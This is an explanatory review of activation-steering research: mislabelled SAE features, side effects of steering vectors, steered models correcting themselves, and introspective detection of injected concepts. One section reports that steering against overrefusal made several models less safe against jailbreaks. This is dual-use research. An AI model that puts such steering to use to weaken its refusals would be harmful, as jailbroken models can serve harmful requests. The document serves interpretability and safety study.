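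The dispute has since extended to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. He calls the audit preliminary and notes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations he includes. According to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

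Researchers can measure how much weak activations matter by setting them to zero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this to the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each token in one Qwen model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that many of them need a larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, compared with 7.8 per cent in Goodfire's test. These results support the commenter's view that strong activations have most of the effect, but the share that can be ignored depends on the model. Both tests were on neurons, and SAE features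 may differ.

### A coffee feature that activates on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested how far Anthropic's results extend beyond its chosen examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 features. OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled the features based on text that activates them.

One feature at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much like the bridge feature. It was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose as the test sentences came closer to the subject. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it chose coffee when the feature was strengthened at a steering coefficient of 2. A coefficient of −2 had the opposite effect. The model ended a sentence about a Swedish breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil with "100% natural"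 instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

A feature at layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it at −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote about a coffin without steering, but used related words such as "casket" instead when steered. It still described a burial, so steering had suppressed the word without changing the subject.

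Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled for Morocco was active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on a photographer's exposure settings. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras.

A demonstration like Anthropic's might not have exposed the mistake about coffins. Strengthening the feature at layer 29 could plausibly have made the model write "coffee", which would have seemed to confirm the label. Only a text about something other than coffee showed that the label was wrong.

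Labels can also leave out what a component adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in answers about both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automated description, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John.

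Ronge and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues had already found signs of this gap. Templeton and colleagues switched features off to measure how much each one contributed to a prediction. These contributions correlated much less with how active the feature was than with an estimate that also took its decoder direction into account. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that output scores improve the choice of features.

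### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and another for coffee's cultural significance. To test whether these labels distinguish the features, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each set. If the labels were accurate, each set should have most strongly activated the feature whose label it was chosen to fit. This happened for two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

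Across all 32 layers, more than 150 features have labels that mention coffee. Three of them share the same label, "references to coffee", but are active on different parts of the same text and change the output differently when steered. Someone who looks up "coffee" in a public catalogue could choose among these three only by trying them out.

A feature's activity can also depend on context in ways that its label does not predict. The feature labelled for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. By contrast, a feature for coffee's origins and effects was active on "Africa" in a phrase about coffee from Africa but not in one about zebras, which is a reasonable response to context.

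Some features hardly distinguish between texts. One labelled for climate change was active on almost 97 per cent of tokens. Others reach their highest activation on the marker that opens every text, sometimes at levels orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. This can distort steering strength when it is measured in multiples of the highest activation. A feature for money and financial information had an activation of 156 on the opening marker, so steering at "five times the highest activation" would set it to 780, even though ordinary text about money never produces an activation close to 156.

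These failures are selected examples, as Golden Gate Claude was, and Ronge and colleagues did not measure how common such failures are. Their SAEs also have about a thousandth as many features as Anthropic's largest one, which may make the features less precise. Some failures may also be due to o4-mini's poor labeling. "The token *coff*" would have been a good label for the feature at layer 29, but that is little help to someone who relies on the published labels.

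### Layer, strength and context

Steering was unreliable even when a feature's label seemed right. At a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 the model named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to deteriorate. With a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, and it was still a robin at 10.

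The results for tennis and tea may be partly chance. Ronge and colleagues sampled the model's words at random, with the same seed each time, and reported one continuation for each setting. If baseball, soccer and basketball were all likely answers, any small disturbance could have changed the model's choice. Sampling fifty answers at each strength would show whether the tennis feature really makes soccer more likely. The robin result is less likely to be chance, because the model gave the same answer at three strengths.

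Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often had little effect. This may be partly because the same coefficient is larger relative to the activations in early layers. Louapre estimates that the typical length of an activation in this type of model is roughly its layer number. If the feature vectors have length 1, a coefficient of 10 adds a vector about 1.7 times as long as a typical activation at layer 6, but only a third as long as one at layer 29.

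They also criticise the safe range that Anthropic found for Claude. A model can keep its accuracy on exam questions because the steering is precise or because the steering has little effect, and an accuracy test alone cannot distinguish the two. This objection to the accuracy test is fair, but Anthropic's separate bias tests did show that answers changed within that range.

### How one behaviour changes many others

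A steering vector that reliably produces the behaviour it is named after can also change other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B for 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, being thorough and disclosing uncertainty. They made their vectors by subtraction and studied ways of answering, so their results do not directly test SAE features for topics.

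For each behaviour, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text did not break down. They steered at five strengths within that range and collected four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They fitted a line to the scores to find the average change in each behaviour as the strength increased. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

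Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were named after, and each of these also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. In the smaller Gemma model, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours and steering for detecting harmful intent affected nine.

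A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the side effects. Vectors that increased initiative, for example, also tended to make explanations more detailed and answers less concise. A vector named after one behaviour may therefore mainly change how much the model elaborates. Answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than wordiness. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the pattern.

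Comparing steering vectors predicted their side effects poorly. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the actual effect on refusals, so it was no better as a safety check.

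Similarity between steering vectors predicts side effects poorly, partly because the effects can depend on which of the two behaviours one steers. In the smaller Gemma model, steering for thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering for uncertainty disclosure made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. But similarity also predicted the effects poorly in the other 74 to 82 per cent of these pairs, where the signs agreed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

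### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and no steered ones. First, they train a probe for each behaviour, a list of weights rⱼ that estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the activations at a later layer. Then they use linear regression to find a matrix W that estimates the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. For a steering vector vᵢ, the predicted effect on behaviour j is proportional to

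(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

W estimates the push's form at the later layer, and the dot product gives the resulting change in the probe's score.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for uncertainty disclosure, the probes are (0.5, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 0.5) for disclosure, and W leaves vectors unchanged. Steering for thoroughness then has a predicted effect of 0.5 on disclosure, while steering for disclosure has a predicted effect of −0.5 on thoroughness. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, which would predict no effect in either case.

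The researchers tested the forecast by hiding the results for one behaviour at a time and predicting them. They did this both for steered behaviours and for behaviours that change as a side effect. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each range covers the three models.

| Method | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
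|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Probes without W | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Full forecast | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Probes applied to actual steered activations | 0.33–0.45 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Results copied from the most similar behaviour | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement on other prompts | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The forecast beat plain similarity in every case, but it matched the measured effects much less closely than two measurements matched each other. The probes seem to be what limits its accuracy, because they did about equally well on real activations from the steered model. Better estimates of how steering changes later activations would therefore not help much. Copying results from a similar behaviour worked better than the forecast, but requires existing measurements of that behaviour.

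The forecast was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease than for predicting which effects would be largest. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, and ranking behaviours by how much they changed under other steering vectors predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did.

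Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which seems too strong for correlations below 0.4. Their main results also cover only the affected behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in ordinary text, which number 37 to 46 depending on the model. The scores are another concern because human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours the researchers highlight, although a second model largely agreed with the judge. The forecast could still be an easy way to decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

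### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

An improved test score may not show what caused the improvement. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering mainly suppressed stereotyped outputs before fine-tuning, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards. Combined scores did not show this difference. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so behaviours overlap more.

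Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for how well steering leaves other behaviours alone, and distinguish three kinds:

- general specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics
- control specificity: closely related behaviours stay as they were
- robust specificity: those related behaviours also hold up in unfamiliar or hostile conditions

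For a bridge feature, control specificity might mean that the model still describes other bridges correctly. Goyal and Daumé chose a case with higher stakes, overrefusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Their example is a request for a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to answer such requests. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which they tested both with and without a preceding jailbreak, a text written to get past the model's refusals.

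The results below are for subtraction vectors, the simplest of the five methods. The examples used to build the vectors included refusals of harmful requests so that the steered model would still refuse them. The safety score is 1 minus a harmfulness score that another model gave the answers.

| Model | Answers to harmless requests | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
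| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

In most cases, steering had little effect on safety when the models received plain harmful requests, and only one method caused a statistically significant drop in general abilities. But all five methods made all four models less safe against jailbreaks. The plain requests were an easier test because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength partly by how well the model still refused such requests, without considering jailbreaks.

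One of the methods removes overrefusal along a direction at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests, so the cosine similarity between the two is zero. Safety against jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25, which fits Ong and colleagues' finding that similarity to the refusal direction is a poor safety check.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. In Qwen, adding jailbreaks to harmful requests moved their activations towards those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also affect jailbroken harmful ones.

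A uniform push towards answering could produce part of this pattern. If we treat the safety scores as probabilities, steering lowered the log-odds of a safe answer in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.9 for plain requests and by 1.2 with a jailbreak. These shifts are similar, but the second changes the score much more because, with a jailbreak, the model was already close to an even chance of answering safely. The shifts in the smaller Llama were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 1.2. A uniform push does not explain the results for Gemma, which became slightly safer on plain requests and less safe against jailbreaks.

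## When a steered model corrects itself

A steered model sometimes breaks off in the middle of an answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the user's question, even though the steering is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and looked for its causes. Only one of the five models tested did it with any regularity, but it recovered in fewer than one answer in twenty.

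### Probability and body positions

The researchers asked models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet. During each answer, they strengthened one SAE feature by adding its decoder direction at every token. The feature had to be unrelated to the question, so they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract ones, because a sudden passage about Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as a mistake than a change of tone.

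The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the steered model's first attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. Haiku counted a second attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again. Unsteered answers averaged between 88 and 92.

In a transcript on their project page, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while they strengthened a feature for human body positions. The model wrote that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward with closed eyes and count every "ting" or "zap", because the number of positions felt is proportional to the probability. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!",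 apologised and described probability as a branch of mathematics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, losing points partly for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes the bending of light.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent the last attempt scored higher than the first. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers and improved in fewer than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so steering must have caused the restarts.

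Steered models still usually drifted or fixated. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so some of the answers without a restart didn't need one. If every first attempt had scored either 90 or 0, the 70B model's average of 26 would mean that about 71 per cent had gone off topic, and that successful corrections had fixed only about 5 per cent of those.

This count misses cases where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but did not use its scores because they were too high. A human gave an average of 3.3 for recovery to the answers that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10.

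Self-correction also occurs within a narrow range of steering strengths. It was most common slightly below the calibrated strength, where the model went off topic but could still write coherently. Stronger steering led to repetition. The effect does not depend on SAEs, since Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself successfully in 3.6 per cent of 278 answers, or about ten, when steered with vectors made from the titles of Wikipedia articles.

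### What triggers a restart

When a steered model writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", it could have detected something wrong in its own activations. It could also be responding to the text it has written, since mentions of zaps are clearly out of place in an answer about probability.

To test the second possibility, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings of 500 to 2,000 characters from steered answers and had an unsteered copy of the model continue them as if they were its own. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of those corrections improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

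So the text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering. Continued steering seems to make a good recovery harder. It may also make restarts rarer, but this is less certain because the comparison left out questions where the steered model corrected itself early, as those answers had no off-topic opening long enough to use. Across all questions, the steered model restarted 7.4 per cent of the time, which is within the range for the unsteered model.

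The text a model has already written can therefore weaken a fixation as well as sustain it. A paragraph about body positions makes further text about body positions more likely, but it also makes "wait" more likely than it would be after a sensible paragraph about probability. The first effect is usually stronger. Even without steering, the model continued from the off-topic opening without correcting itself at least 86 per cent of the time.

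### Staying on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted, it still has to finish the answer while the push continues. The on-topic text it has just written should help. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much it helps, using 447 answers in which the 70B model had corrected itself. They scored only the text that followed, on a scale that is not comparable with the earlier scores:

| Steered text that the judge scored | Average score |
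|---|---|
| Written with no text before it | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passages were as long as the corrected part of the answer. They raised the score by about 22 points, while the real corrections were about 46 points above the baseline. Ordinary on-topic context therefore explains roughly half of the recovery.

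McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other half. An explicit correction may be a stronger cue than a neutral passage because it states that the previous subject was a mistake. Restarting may also activate other features, or later layers may use the steering itself as a sign of what to suppress. Louapre suspected similar suppression when clamping worked better than adding in his Eiffel Tower model, but McKenzie and colleagues' experiments used only adding.

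Selection may also explain some of the gap. The researchers define the effect as a restart that improves the answer. If all 447 answers met that definition, the last row contains only successful recoveries, while the middle row contains new continuations that were not selected for quality. Scoring a second, fresh continuation after each correction would remove this selection advantage.

### Changing how often it happens

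To find features involved in self-correction, the researchers paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two cases. When all 26 were held at zero, the share of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B restarted fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful corrections fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce either figure.

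The 26 features evidently contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them. The features are also a mixed group. Only about half are more active on off-topic text, and their labels include hesitation, definitions of technical terms and document formatting.

A repeat on 20 new questions gives weaker support than the paper claims. The paper reports that successful corrections fell by 30 to 45 per cent, but removing all 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 24 per cent. Only the tests that removed part of the set reached the stated range. Each test had about 240 answers, so the differences amount to three to five answers.

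Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. The share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers containing a restart rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and the share containing a successful correction rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. About half of the restarts improved the answer in both cases, so the instruction led to more attempts but did not make them more likely to succeed.

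Training had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on made-up answers, each containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training set, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They report on the project page that successful corrections rose from 0.4 to 18.3 per cent of answers. A small model can therefore learn to correct itself more often than the 70B model does by default.

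### Detecting a concept before writing about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published in October 2025, that tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect steering before it affects their text. Lindsey points out that a model steered to obsess about something may recognise this after a few sentences by reading its own output. He does not count that as introspection, which by his definition must depend directly on the model's internal state.

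Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. He made the steering vectors by subtracting activations and added each one from just before the question until the end of the answer. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identify the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer (about two-thirds of the way up) and the best strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything. To check that the vectors did not simply make the model say yes, Lindsey also added them during unrelated questions to which the normal answer is no. The model did not say yes more often.

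Success depended on injection strength, much as steering does, with the best results at 2 and 4 on the study's own scale. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was weaker. At higher strengths the concept took over the answer, so injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and even stronger injections often produced garbled text. Fixation appeared mostly at strengths where the model could no longer report the injection, which may be why Golden Gate Claude gave little sign of detecting its own steering.

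In one failed trial, the model said that it detected no injected thought, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", when the injected concept was the ocean. This is much like Golden Gate Claude's denials. In another, the model first denied an injection, but then described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd" and correctly named the concept. Lindsey does not count such cases as successes, since the model may have worked out the concept from the word it had just written. McKenzie and colleagues' restarts are probably the same kind of behaviour as this second example.

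The 20 per cent also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of 50 trials with an injection, up from 20 per cent, but only two of the answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. A steered model therefore probably won't report the steering to a user unprompted.

Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that these models detect injected concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms, and that models with only their initial training lack the mechanism. Detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms, and naming happens in later layers. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by 53 per cent, so training a model to refuse may hide some of this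 ability.

If the two steps are separate, a model could detect that something is wrong without being able to tell what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes this position after experiments with 821 concepts in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. Lindsey's tests with random directions, which stand for no known concept, are consistent with it. At a high enough strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named had no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up.

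### Are larger models harder to steer?

In a study published in *Science* in February 2026, researchers steered several large open models towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. They found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), but they could not test closed models such as Claude. McKenzie and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, because the one model that often corrected itself was also the largest they tested.

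*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that work, describes the method. The researchers train a classifier at every layer to detect the concept, and find the direction that most affects the classifier's output. They then add these directions at all layers and all tokens, with a strength chosen for each concept and model.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The *Science* study measured how readily a model takes on a concept. McKenzie and colleagues measured how often a model recovered, after setting the steering strength so that first attempts would be about equally bad in every model. That removes most of the difference in how easily the models can be steered. Suppose steering takes hold in 90 per cent of a large model's answers and 60 per cent of a small one's, and only the large model corrects itself,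 in 5 per cent of the affected answers. Steering would still succeed in about 86 per cent of the large model's answers, compared with 60 per cent of the small one's.

The concepts also differed. A model can answer most questions as someone who is afraid of marriage, so it has no obvious mistake to correct, whereas zaps in an explanation of probability are plainly wrong. A more capable model may be better both at playing the character and at recognising the mistake. It may also stay usable under stronger steering, as the 70B Llama's smaller loss of accuracy under Auto Steer suggests.

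The choice of layer to steer may also matter. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, leaving 47 later layers that could compensate, and the 8B model at layer 19 of 32, leaving 13. They chose layer 33 because it gave clearer corrections, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison. Steering at every layer, as in the *Science* study, leaves no unsteered layers to compensate. But depth can't be the whole explanation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, they also picked the layer with the most self-correction, just under halfway up, and the model still recovered in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Because only one of the five models stands out, they cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training.

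The trend in the *Science* study is also open to question, because a small model can look hard to steer when the steering vectors are poor. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, returned to the same 512 concepts with Llama 3.1 8B. To find a vector, they compare prompts that begin with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" with prompts that don't. The activations have to come from some token, and the earlier study always used the same one, a formatting marker near the end of the prompt. The new method chooses, at each layer, the token that pays most attention to the instruction. The table gives the share of concepts that the model could be steered towards:

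| Kind of concept | Fixed token, as in the earlier study | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a particular place | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Two further improvements raised the 8B model's figure to about 95 per cent, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better on this set of concepts. If the fixed token suited larger models better, part of their reported advantage would come from the method rather than their size.

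Other evidence suggests larger models are harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues, in which subtraction vectors had less effect in larger models. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test on Gemma 3 models. Its author tried to make them say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl by steering with the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the largest became incoherent before giving it.

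The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so a single vector cannot easily override them. This would apply much more to known facts than to topics, because a model can mention a bridge without contradicting anything it has learned. Commenters objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering vector and very few questions. The author largely agreed and thinks false facts are probably an unusually difficult target.
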